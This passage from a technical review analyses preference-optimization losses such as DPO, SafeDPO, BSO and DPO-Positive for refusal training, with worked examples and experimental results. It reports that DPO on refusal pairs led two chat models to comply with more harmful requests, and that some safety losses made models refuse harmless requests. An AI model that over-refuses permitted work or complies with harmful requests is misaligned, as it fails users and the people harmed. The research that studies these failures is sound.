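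Cherednichenko and Klypa think that DPO trains too much on pairs the model already gets right, which is the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' diagnosis. Their own loss reduces the weight sooner. It uses no reference model in its preference term, and its weight is

σ(−g − τ), where g = log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)

With τ set to 1, a pair has a weight of only 0.27 when the model finds the two responses equally probable, and less once it favours the chosen one. A second term pulls the log-probabilities of both responses back towards their reference values. The resulting models were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO, but they over-refused less and gave better answers.

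That result is a problem for the saturation argument, since the loss gives correct pairs less weight and safety drops little. It is unclear which part of the loss preserves safety, however, because the second term also keeps refusals from losing probability, and chosen responses lost much less probability with this loss than with DPO. The result also might not hold for short refusals paired with long harmful answers. The PIN pair would start with g = 185, so the preference term would give it almost no weight from the first step.

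In the same experiments, Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β on Llama-3.1 and found that it did not predictably control how far DPO moved the model from its reference, which supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues on that point. At β = 0.01, the quality of the model's answers collapsed.

### What happens without a weight

If saturation is the problem, removing the weight would keep the push equally strong on every pair throughout training, but it can also make the model's output meaningless. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were generally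 meaningless.

They blamed the unlimited push against rejected responses, which can continue long after those responses have become extremely rare and can damage the rest of the model's language. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained directly against harmful answers without NPO's fading weight. Accuracy dropped substantially on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

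These failures are not evidence against a constant coefficient on refusals. Cross-entropy has a natural stopping point because a refusal's probability cannot exceed 1, and the loss's gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. DOOR keeps the coefficient constant only for the refusal and lets the weight on the harmful answer shrink.

### Offsets that keep safety pairs in training

Another option is to keep DPO's comparison but require a wider gap, as SimPO does with its target margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) asks for a larger gap when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. Its loss can be written with an offset Δ:

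loss = −log σ(m − Δ), which gives a weight of σ(Δ − m)

The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' rewards, and an offset of zero gives ordinary DPO. In a summarisation experiment, the difference came from people's ratings of the summaries.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety. It starts with pairs in which raters have chosen the more helpful response and separately marked each response as safe or unsafe. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps the two. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. Every remaining pair has a safe chosen response. The loss adds a fixed offset when the rejected response is unsafe and is ordinary DPO when both are safe.

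With Δ = 4, the PIN pair would start with a weight of 0.98 and still have 0.50 at a margin of 4, where DPO's weight is 0.018. The weight would not fall to 0.018 until the margin reached 8, which at β = 0.1 requires another 40 nats of separation between the two responses. The refusal can contribute at most 15 nats in total, so most of the extra separation has to come from making the scam message less likely. An offset therefore delays saturation but, unlike cross-entropy, does not direct the extra training towards the refusal.

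In their slides, Kim and colleagues report near-perfect safety but acknowledge that the method makes the model more conservative. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that SafeDPO was among the safest methods and refused more harmless requests. A single offset may also suit some harms better than others. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own offset, which adapts during training, because treating all categories the same can leave a few relatively unsafe.

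### Are safety offsets only a heuristic?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's authors added the offset as a heuristic and did not derive it from the goal of training. They then supply a derivation. It begins by subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response:

safe reward = r − C × u, where u is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one

As in the derivation of DPO, the best model's margin equals the difference between the two rewards, now including the penalty:

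m = r(chosen) − r(rejected) − C × [u(chosen) − u(rejected)]

The labels record which response is more helpful, so the probability of a label is σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Rearranging the equation for m and substituting gives

loss = −log σ(m + C × [u(chosen) − u(rejected)])

When the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, the bracket is −1 and the loss becomes −log σ(m − C). This is SafeDPO's loss, with the penalty C as the offset.

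The derivation assumes that labels record helpfulness, but it omits an important part of the method: the developer swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs, and the labels on those pairs no longer record helpfulness. Nguyen and colleagues also swap pairs, arguing that a very large penalty would reverse the preference anyway but would make training unstable. Swapping may be the norm for clear refusal pairs, because a rater who judges only helpfulness would often choose a ready-to-send scam message over a refusal to write it.

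Kim and colleagues claim that the offset improves safety without changing the theoretical optimum. An argument from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues makes this plausible. After the swaps, safe responses always beat unsafe ones, so the ideal margin is infinite with any finite offset. The offset changes only the strength of the gradient at each margin.

Nguyen and colleagues also wanted a weight that would not level off. DPO's weight can never exceed 1, so even a large offset can at most double the starting weight of a safety pair. Their method, Bregman safety optimization (BSO), offers a family of losses based on the same derivation. The version they recommend has the weight

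(e^(−(1+λ)z) + e^(λz)) / 4

Here z is m − C for a safe response paired with an unsafe one, and m for two safe responses. The constant λ controls how steeply the weight rises for pairs that fall short of the target. With the preferred value, λ = 0.2, the weight is 0.5 at z = 0, dips to about 0.38 and then slowly rises again as the pair gets easier, so the loss never saturates.

Their preferred penalty, C = 30, gives a safe-versus-unsafe pair a starting weight of about 10^15 under the published formula, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. Training capped the overall size of each gradient, which would keep the updates finite. But in any batch with safe-versus-unsafe pairs, those pairs would account for almost the whole update until their margins had grown a great deal.

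BSO produced safer and more helpful answers than SafeDPO on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The main evaluation used automated scores for helpfulness and harm, so it did not directly measure over-refusal or resistance to attacks.

The results depended heavily on the settings. On the Qwen model, a small penalty barely improved safety, and penalties of 40 or more made answers less helpful without making them safer. Raising λ above 0.2 gradually worsened the results, and at 0.6 both helpfulness and safety dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that pairs of two safe responses help keep the model useful, and that training suffers when safety pairs outweigh these pairs too heavily.

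## The view that update direction, not weight, sends probability to unintended answers

Offsets and steeper weighting curves keep a safety pair in training for longer, which helps only if training on that pair makes the model safer. When Razin and colleagues trained two chat models on pairs in which compliance was never preferred to refusal, both models began to comply with many more harmful requests. The researchers trace the problem to the update direction, which raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. A gradient weight changes the size of this update but not its direction.

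### When the chosen response loses probability

Likelihood displacement occurs when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the preference loss improves. The probability lost by the chosen and rejected responses goes to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are equally good, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

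Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on datasets with many pairs or long responses, or on the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. To rule out most of these causes, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt gave a statement related to the idea that the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of fine-tuning on such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO with β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten randomly chosen prompts and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

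The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Fall in the chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
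| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |

Training OLMo for five steps to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 40 percentage points on average. The probability rose in all eight retained runs. When the two responses had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" and "No", the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

The reversal in OLMo was temporary, however. By step 25, the largest gains had gone to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. By step 100, the tokens with the largest gains in all three models meant the same as the chosen token. In Llama, the probability of "Sure" itself ended about 86 points higher than it started. These tests show that DPO can send probability to the opposite answer, but not that the probability will stay there.

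Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

### How "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

To choose its next token, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector W of the same length. The token's score is the inner product of h and W, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

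Razin and colleagues simplify the mathematics by letting training adjust h directly, although in a real model it depends on many shared parameters. To widen the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, DPO moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected). This changes the score of any token z in proportion to

W(z) · [W(chosen) − W(rejected)]

For the chosen token, this is the squared length of its output vector minus that vector's inner product with the rejected token's. The larger the inner product, the less the chosen token's score rises, and if the inner product exceeds the squared length, the score falls. Any other token's score rises if its output vector points in a similar direction to the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

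Suppose "No" has the output vector (2, 1), "Never" has (3, −1) and "Yes" has (−2, 1). The first number might represent how negative the word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives a difference, (−1, 2), that points partly away from negativity and towards "Yes". The table shows the effect of moving h by 0.1 times this difference.

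| Token | Inner product with the difference | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Never (rejected) | −5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The step succeeded by DPO's measure, because "No" went from 17 to 28 times as likely as "Never", but "Yes" gained the most probability.

Training also adjusts the output vectors, which always raises the chosen token's score and lowers the rejected one's. Displacement occurs only when the movement of h outweighs this help. With p₊ and p₋ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, the full result is

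rate of change of log p₊ = β × weight × [A − (1 − p₊ + p₋) × W(chosen) · W(rejected) − B]

Here A is never negative and collects the terms that help the chosen token. B is the sum, over all other tokens z, of z's probability times W(z) · [W(chosen) − W(rejected)]. Displacement is therefore most likely when the chosen and rejected tokens' output vectors overlap strongly, or when their difference favours tokens that are already fairly likely.

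Measurements in the three models fit this explanation. Razin and colleagues split W(chosen) − W(rejected) into a part along the chosen token's output vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases they checked. In Gemma-2B, with "No" as the chosen token and "Never" as the rejected one, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the other part 0.16, so nearly all of the movement was in directions unrelated to "No".

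### Measuring similarity between whole responses

A longer response has a hidden vector at every position, and training on one position affects the others. Razin and colleagues derived how the chosen response's log-probability changes in this case. Besides the output vectors of the first tokens, it depends on inner products between the hidden vectors of the two responses, each multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they replaced them all with 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S₊ is the sum of the chosen response's hidden vectors and S₋ the sum of the rejected one's,

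CHES = S₊ · S₋ − S₊ · S₊

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, which should lead to more displacement. Replacing the coefficients is crude, so the score needed testing. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and a comparison of only the final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

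A long rejected response raises the score simply by adding more terms, which is a problem for refusals. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors on UltraFeedback were positive, so nearly every added term increases the total. If every inner product were 1, the PIN pair, with its 20-token refusal and 200-token scam message, would score 20 × 200 − 20 × 20 = 3,600 and look far more dangerous than a pair of 20-token refusals, which would score 0.

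For their safety data, Razin and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden vectors instead of summing them. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers then tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Averaging is a practical correction for length that does not follow from their theorem, so the theory alone does not establish that clear refusal pairs are safe from displacement.

### How refusal training made two models comply more

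The main safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues removed 15 of them, set aside 15% of the rest for testing, and sampled two responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. When both responses were the same type, a reward model picked the better one.

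Because the models already refused so often, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO for one epoch, with β = 0.1. The table gives refusal rates on the training prompts. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in the chosen responses' average log-probability |
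|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 nats |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 nats |

One prompt asked for an email persuading retired women to join a healthcare pyramid scheme. In both of its original responses, Llama declined in almost the same words and offered other help. After training, it wrote the email. The training data did not reward helpfulness over refusal, so an ordinary trade-off between the two does not explain the drop in refusals.

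Refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Choosing the winner at random instead of using the reward model gave similar results, which suggests that the reward model's preferences did not cause the drop. IPO also caused displacement and lower refusal rates.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on clear refusal pairs, using human-labelled responses from a range of other models. The chosen refusals gained 54.6 nats in Gemma and 24.9 in Llama, and refusal rates did not collapse. However, these runs used a learning rate of 0.000001, a fifth of the rate in the main experiment, which may account for part of the difference. In each case, the researchers had picked the highest rate they tried at which the loss still fell.

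A fall in the chosen responses' probability also does not determine how a model will behave. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, refusal rates rose even though the chosen responses' log-probability fell by 45.7 nats in Gemma and 27.7 in Llama. Presumably, some of the lost probability went to other refusals.

The experiment was also short. One pass through about 370 training prompts in batches of 32 is only about a dozen updates. In the single-token tests, the opposite answers gained probability early and then lost it, but those tests used a different learning rate and repeated the same prompt, so their timing is not directly comparable. It is unclear whether longer training would have restored the refusals.

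Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, DPO on self-sampled pairs lowered attack success on the Apertus model.

### Gradient entanglement

The same effect can be described without output vectors or hidden vectors. Write g₊ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g₋ for the gradient of the rejected one's. As Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed, one small step of DPO changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

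change in chosen = C × (g₊ · g₊ − g₊ · g₋)

change in rejected = C × (g₊ · g₋ − g₋ · g₋)

where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. The product g₊ · g₋ appears in both lines, so the push against one response also moves the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

The chosen response loses probability when g₊ · g₋ is larger than g₊ · g₊, the squared length of its own gradient. The rejected response gains probability when g₊ · g₋ is larger than g₋ · g₋. These two changes cannot happen in the same step, because the gap between the responses never shrinks. But if the two gradients are similar enough, both responses lose probability when the rejected one has the longer gradient, and both gain probability when the chosen one does. The second case is also a safety problem, because a harmful answer can become more likely while the loss improves.

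Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts. By the end of training, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses had both risen in Mistral 7B and both fallen in Llama-3 8B. They found that the rejected response often had the larger gradient norm, which would make it more common for both log-probabilities to fall.

Razin and colleagues started from the same inner product and derived formulas for what makes it large inside the model. Yuan and colleagues instead varied the text. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. When each response was just "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response gained probability. When both responses continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one lost probability, and it lost more when they continued with "sentiment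 based on my judgement". The gradients of the two responses became more similar as the shared ending got longer.

These results support the link with similarity better than the exact threshold. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients still met the condition under which the chosen response's probability should rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which assumes very small steps, was too loose.

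The condition did better in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which derived the same condition and tracked it while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, and g₊ · g₊ − g₊ · g₋ went from positive to negative, as the formula predicts. The direction of the effect can therefore change during a run.

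### Why reweighting a pair cannot reverse its effect

The gradient weight appears only inside C, which is positive and multiplies both changes, so it does not affect which way either response moves. If g₊ · g₊ is 4, g₋ · g₋ is 16 and g₊ · g₋ is 6, the chosen response changes by −2C and the rejected one by −10C. Both fall faster at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.018, but at either weight the chosen response loses one nat for every five that the rejected one loses.

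The same reasoning covers a whole training run on a single pair. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, the weight determines only how fast the model moves along its path. DPO, the sigmoid loss and ROPO's loss all multiply the same update direction by a positive number, so models that start from the same point follow the same path under all three. At any given margin they reach, the models are identical and have the same probability of refusing. Real training uses larger steps and optimisers such as Adam, so the match would only be approximate.

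The weight can still affect how far the model moves along the path. In a run like Jian and colleagues', where the chosen response's probability rises before it falls, a loss that saturates early might leave the model near the best point. An offset delays saturation by keeping the weight high for longer, which would carry the model further into the decline and can therefore make displacement worse. This is consistent with Meng and colleagues' SimPO results, in which higher target margins lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses.

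A negative weight, like IPO's beyond its target, would move the model back along the path. In the numerical example, this would raise the refusal's log-probability, but it would raise the harmful answer's five times as fast. The cancellation does not apply to losses that weight the two responses unequally or add an SFT term, because they change the direction of the combined update.

### The squeezing effect

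In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) attribute the lost probability to training that pushes down an already unlikely response. They tracked many responses during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected ones, and found that all of them lost probability. That probability went to the response the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token.

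The cause is the softmax function. Lowering the log-probability of one token by gradient descent reduces that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these other tokens has its score rise the most.

Suppose a model that usually complies assigns these probabilities to the first token of its answer to the PIN request: "Sure" 0.70, "Here" 0.20, "I" 0.09 and "Absolutely" 0.01. The refusal begins with "I" and the rejected response begins with "Absolutely". A step of size 1 against "Absolutely" changes the four scores by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The last column of the table shows the result when the same step also pushes up "I", as DPO does.

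| First token | Before | After pushing down "Absolutely" | After also pushing up "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.610 |
| Here | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| I (opens the refusal) | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.213 |
| Absolutely (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

"Absolutely" could lose only one percentage point, but "Sure" gained ten. Most of that gain came from "Here" and "I", so lowering the probability of one way of complying made the model more likely to comply in another way and less likely to refuse. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

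On this view, squeezing explains why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model than on those written by people or other models. A sampled response is usually fairly likely under the model, so lowering its probability causes less squeezing. DPO's weight also limits the effect by shrinking as the margin grows.

Razin and colleagues argue that the squeezing effect cannot be the whole explanation, for the reason shown in the last column. When DPO pushes up "I" and pushes down "Absolutely" by equal amounts, the changes to the other tokens' scores cancel, and "I", which opens the refusal, gains probability. They proved that if the hidden vector stays fixed and each response is a single token, the chosen response cannot lose probability. Displacement in their single-token tests must therefore come from changes in the hidden vector, which Ren and Sutherland leave out of their simplest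 model.

The cancellation is weaker in longer responses. Once the refusal and the scam message diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so the upward push on the refusal does not directly offset the downward push on the later tokens of the scam message. Squeezing may occur there. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real language models, but they consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues.

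Ren and Sutherland argue that the probability goes to whatever was already likely, while Razin and colleagues argue that it goes to tokens whose output vectors align with the update direction, whether or not they were likely. In a model that already refuses most harmful requests, Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect alone should usually favour refusals when training pushes down an unlikely harmful answer. But in the SORRY-Bench experiment, most of the rejected responses were refusals that the model had sampled itself, and compliance with harmful requests rose. Similarity between the responses explains that result more easily, although the experiment did not separate the two mechanisms.

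Jian and colleagues state a theorem that when the chosen response loses probability, most of that probability goes to the model's most likely output. This conflicts with Razin and colleagues' formula, under which even a very likely token can lose probability if its output vector points in the wrong direction. Jian and colleagues tested their claim by training a small model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving its most likely response out of the data. That response gained probability, but so did the chosen ones, so the test did not cover the case where the chosen response loses probability. It also used only one question.

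### How weight and direction may work together

The cancellation argument applies to a pair trained alone. In a dataset, pairs compete, and their relative weights can decide whether a refusal becomes more or less likely. In Razin and colleagues' formula for several prompts with single-token responses, the change in a chosen response's likelihood is the sum of the effects of its own pair and all the other pairs, each multiplied by that pair's weight.

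Training on other pairs can lower a refusal's probability in two ways. First, the same response, such as "I can't help with that", may be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. This is likely in data with many pairs of two refusals. Second, even if no pair rejects the refusal, training on a pair for another prompt can raise the probability of that pair's chosen response on this prompt too, leaving less probability for the refusal.

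Pairs of similar responses may also keep their weight for longer. For a pair trained alone with plain gradient descent, the margin grows at a rate proportional to the weight times the squared length of g₊ − g₋. When the two gradients are nearly the same, their difference is small, so the margin grows slowly and the weight stays high. A clear refusal pair, by contrast, can gain margin quickly and saturate. Sun and colleagues made the related observation that the margins of ambiguous pairs tend to stay near zero.

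Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of clear refusal pairs and pairs of similar refusals, and every gradient has length 1. The two gradients are at right angles in the clear pairs and have an inner product of 0.9 in the similar pairs. The table shows both groups when the clear pairs reach a margin of 4, assuming that each pair's margin depends only on its own training and that the gradients stay constant. A group's share is its weight times the length of its update direction, divided by the total for both groups.

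| | Clear refusal pairs | Pairs of similar refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of g₊ − g₋ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Weight at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the update at the start | 76% | 24% |
| Margin later | 4 | 1.6 |
| Weight later | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| Share of the update later | 26% | 74% |

This shift could reverse the net effect on refusals. For example, if a clear pair raises the log-probability of a typical refusal by 1 per unit of weight and a similar pair lowers it by 0.3, the net effect at the start is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.35. Later it is 0.018 × 1 − 0.16 × 0.3 = −0.03. Each kind of pair still changes the log-probability in the same direction, but the net effect becomes negative because the clear pairs have lost so much weight.

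A bell-shaped weight would not prevent this, because it is largest at margins near zero, where pairs of similar responses stay longest. SafeDPO's offset might, because it would keep the weight high for clear pairs but not for pairs of two refusals.

This account is an inference from the formulas, and the SORRY-Bench experiment does not test it. Same-type pairs outnumbered clear ones from the start, and training on pairs of two refusals lowered refusal rates even with no clear pairs to saturate. So the collapse in that experiment does not require any shift in weight.

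Researchers could test this inference directly by training two copies of a model on the same mixture of clear and similar pairs. They would train one with ordinary DPO. For the other, they would rescale the weights at each step so that both groups of pairs kept their initial shares of the update. If the inference is right, refusals should first gain and then lose probability in the ordinary run, and the later loss should be smaller or absent in the rescaled run. If refusals lose the same amount of probability in both runs, the direction of the updates would be enough to explain the loss.

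## The view that preferred and rejected responses need separate weights

Giving the chosen and rejected responses separate weights can change whether training on a pair makes the refusal more or less likely, which a single weight for the whole pair cannot do. In Chen and colleagues' decomposition, preference losses share the same two gradients and differ only in their chosen and rejected weights. On this view, the ratio between the two weights determines whether training can make a harmful answer less likely without making the refusal less likely too.

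### The disentanglement band

Write w₊ and w₋ for the chosen and rejected weights, and g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

rate of change of log π(chosen) = w₊ × (g₊ · g₊) − w₋ × (g₊ · g₋)

rate of change of log π(rejected) = w₊ × (g₊ · g₋) − w₋ × (g₋ · g₋)

Yuan and colleagues had already derived the same equations for a single training step. With equal weights, the equations give the entanglement condition for DPO. With unequal weights, a developer can counteract a large g₊ · g₋ by raising w₊ or lowering w₋.

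Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and let N be the length of g₋ divided by the length of g₊. Chen and colleagues found that ρ is usually positive in fine-tuning. In that case, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

ρ × N ≤ w₊/w₋ ≤ N/ρ

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both responses lose probability, and above it, both gain. If the cosine is zero or negative, any ratio of positive weights works.

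Suppose g₊ has length 2, g₋ has length 4, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Then N is 2, g₊ · g₋ is 6.4, and the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5.

| Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.4 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.6 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |

DPO weights the chosen and rejected responses equally, which gives the chosen response too little weight, so the refusal loses probability. Doubling the chosen weight fixes this, but tripling it makes both the refusal and the harmful answer more likely.

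The band narrows as the two gradients become more alike. The next table shows this for different cosines, with the same gradient lengths and a weight ratio of 2, which is always in the middle of the band.

| Cosine | Band | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 20 | +7.2 | −14.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 4 | +4.0 | −8.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 to 2.5 | +1.6 | −3.2 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 to 2.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

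At a cosine of 0.99, even the ideal ratio barely changes the probability of either response. Separate weights would therefore protect a refusal paired with a near-copy of itself mainly by leaving the pair with almost no effect on training. Clear refusal pairs probably have a lower cosine because their two responses share little text. At a cosine of 0.1, DPO's equal weights would already be inside the band unless one gradient were more than ten times as long as the other.

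### Reward calibration

The safest place in the band is its middle on a logarithmic scale, where w₊/w₋ equals N. Random variation between batches is then least likely to push the ratio past either edge. Yuan and colleagues had suggested getting this ratio by dividing each response's gradient by its own length. Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, instead rescales the weights of an existing loss:

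new chosen weight = w₊ × √(N ÷ (w₊/w₋))

new rejected weight = w₋ ÷ √(N ÷ (w₊/w₋))

For DPO on the invented pair, this multiplies the chosen weight by 1.41 and divides the rejected weight by the same number, so the new ratio is 2. This changes the gradient of the loss but not its value. To save time, Chen and colleagues estimate N from the gradients of the output layer, or of the last trainable adapter layers, and smooth the estimates with a running average. Training Mistral-7B took about 3% longer on average.

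Calibration does not prevent saturation, because both new weights are proportional to √(w₊ × w₋), which for DPO is still βσ(−m). In a loss with a constant SFT term, calibration introduces saturation on the chosen side. The SFT term would otherwise keep the chosen weight up, but exact calibration shrinks that weight as the rejected weight approaches zero.

Chen and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback, with and without calibration. Calibration usually moved the weight ratio into the band, and the likelihood of chosen responses then more often held steady while that of rejected responses fell. The effect on ability was less consistent. The table gives average scores across six general benchmarks for Mistral-7B and four for Pythia-2.8B.

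| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SimPO | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B looks like recovery from a failed run. The baseline model scored 36.13, and uncalibrated DPO reached 36.84 when trained for two epochs instead of one, compared with 36.93 with calibration. On Pythia-2.8B, the best average came from an uncalibrated run of direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), a loss that treats the two responses separately. That run left the band, and calibration lowered its score. A model can therefore do well on these benchmarks without staying in the band, though they measure knowledge and reasoning rather than refusal.

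### SFT terms and DPO-Positive

An SFT term raises the chosen weight by a constant λ and leaves the rejected weight alone. CPO adds one to a loss without a reference model. Regularized preference optimization (RPO) adds one to ordinary DPO, as Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, describe it. In both cases,

w₊/w₋ = 1 + λ/w₋

This ratio grows without limit as the pair saturates. With RPO at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, both parts of the chosen weight start at 0.05, so the ratio starts at 2, in the middle of the band for the invented pair. It passes the band's upper edge at a margin of about 0.7 and reaches 29 at a margin of 4. Above that edge, the harmful answer gains probability along with the refusal.

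Two things limit the damage. If the harmful answer gains enough probability to shrink the margin, the rejected weight grows again and counteracts the gain. The refusal's gradient also tends to shrink as the refusal becomes nearly certain, which raises N and moves the whole band upwards.

Experiments show both the benefit and the risk. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the log-probability of the chosen response consistently rose under CPO and other losses with an explicit term for that response. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia runs, CPO often pushed the ratio to or past the upper edge of the band, and both responses became more likely. CPO is riskiest on pairs that start out saturated, such as the PIN example. If the cosine is positive, the SFT term makes the scam message more likely along with the refusal.

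DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, steps in only when the chosen response has lost probability. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give,

loss = −log σ(m − λL)

where L is the number of nats that the chosen response has lost relative to the reference model, or zero if it has lost none. While L is positive, the chosen weight is (β + λ) × σ(λL − m) and the rejected weight is β × σ(λL − m). The penalty therefore changes the ratio from 1 to 1 + λ/β and also increases both weights, because it makes the pair look less well learned.

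Suppose the refusal has lost 20 nats and the scam message 60, with β and λ both 0.1. DPO's margin is then 4, so it has almost stopped training on the pair. DPO-Positive subtracts 2 from that margin, which makes the chosen weight about 13 times as large as DPO's and the rejected weight nearly 7 times as large.

The ratio of 2 in this example would suit a pair with N = 2 and a cosine of 0.8. With N = 3 and the same cosine, the band would start at 2.4, so a ratio of 2 would be too low and the refusal's probability would keep falling. DPO-Positive also becomes ordinary DPO once the refusal regains its original probability, which makes it better at preserving refusals than at teaching them. If the reference model refuses a request 1% of the time, the loss has no extra term to raise that rate.

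### Losses that treat the two responses separately

KTO, DIL and DDRO have no shared margin, so changes in the harmful answer's log-probability do not affect the refusal's weight. Xiao and colleagues derived DIL from imitation learning, and Higuchi and Suzuki derived DDRO from methods for estimating the ratio between two probability distributions. Let a be the change in the refusal's log-probability relative to the reference model, and b the same change for the harmful answer. The table uses Chen and colleagues' formulas, with three versions of DIL, and shows what happens when a response's log-probability falls by 4 nats.

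| Loss | Chosen weight | Rejected weight | Chosen weight at a = −4 | Rejected weight at b = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIL-BCE | σ(−a) | σ(b) | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | e^b | 1 | 0.018 |
| DIL-LSIF | e^a | e^(2b) | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| DDRO | 1 | e^b ÷ (2 − e^b) | 1 | 0.009 |

DIL-UKL and DDRO put a constant weight of 1 on the refusal, which amounts to ordinary cross-entropy training. DIL-BCE puts more weight on a refusal that is losing probability and less on one that has gained a few nats. DIL-LSIF does the opposite, so it does little to raise a refusal that has already lost probability. KTO's bell-shaped weight has the same weakness because it treats a refusal that has lost a lot of probability like a mislabelled example. The ratio can then drop below the band just when the refusal needs the most weight.

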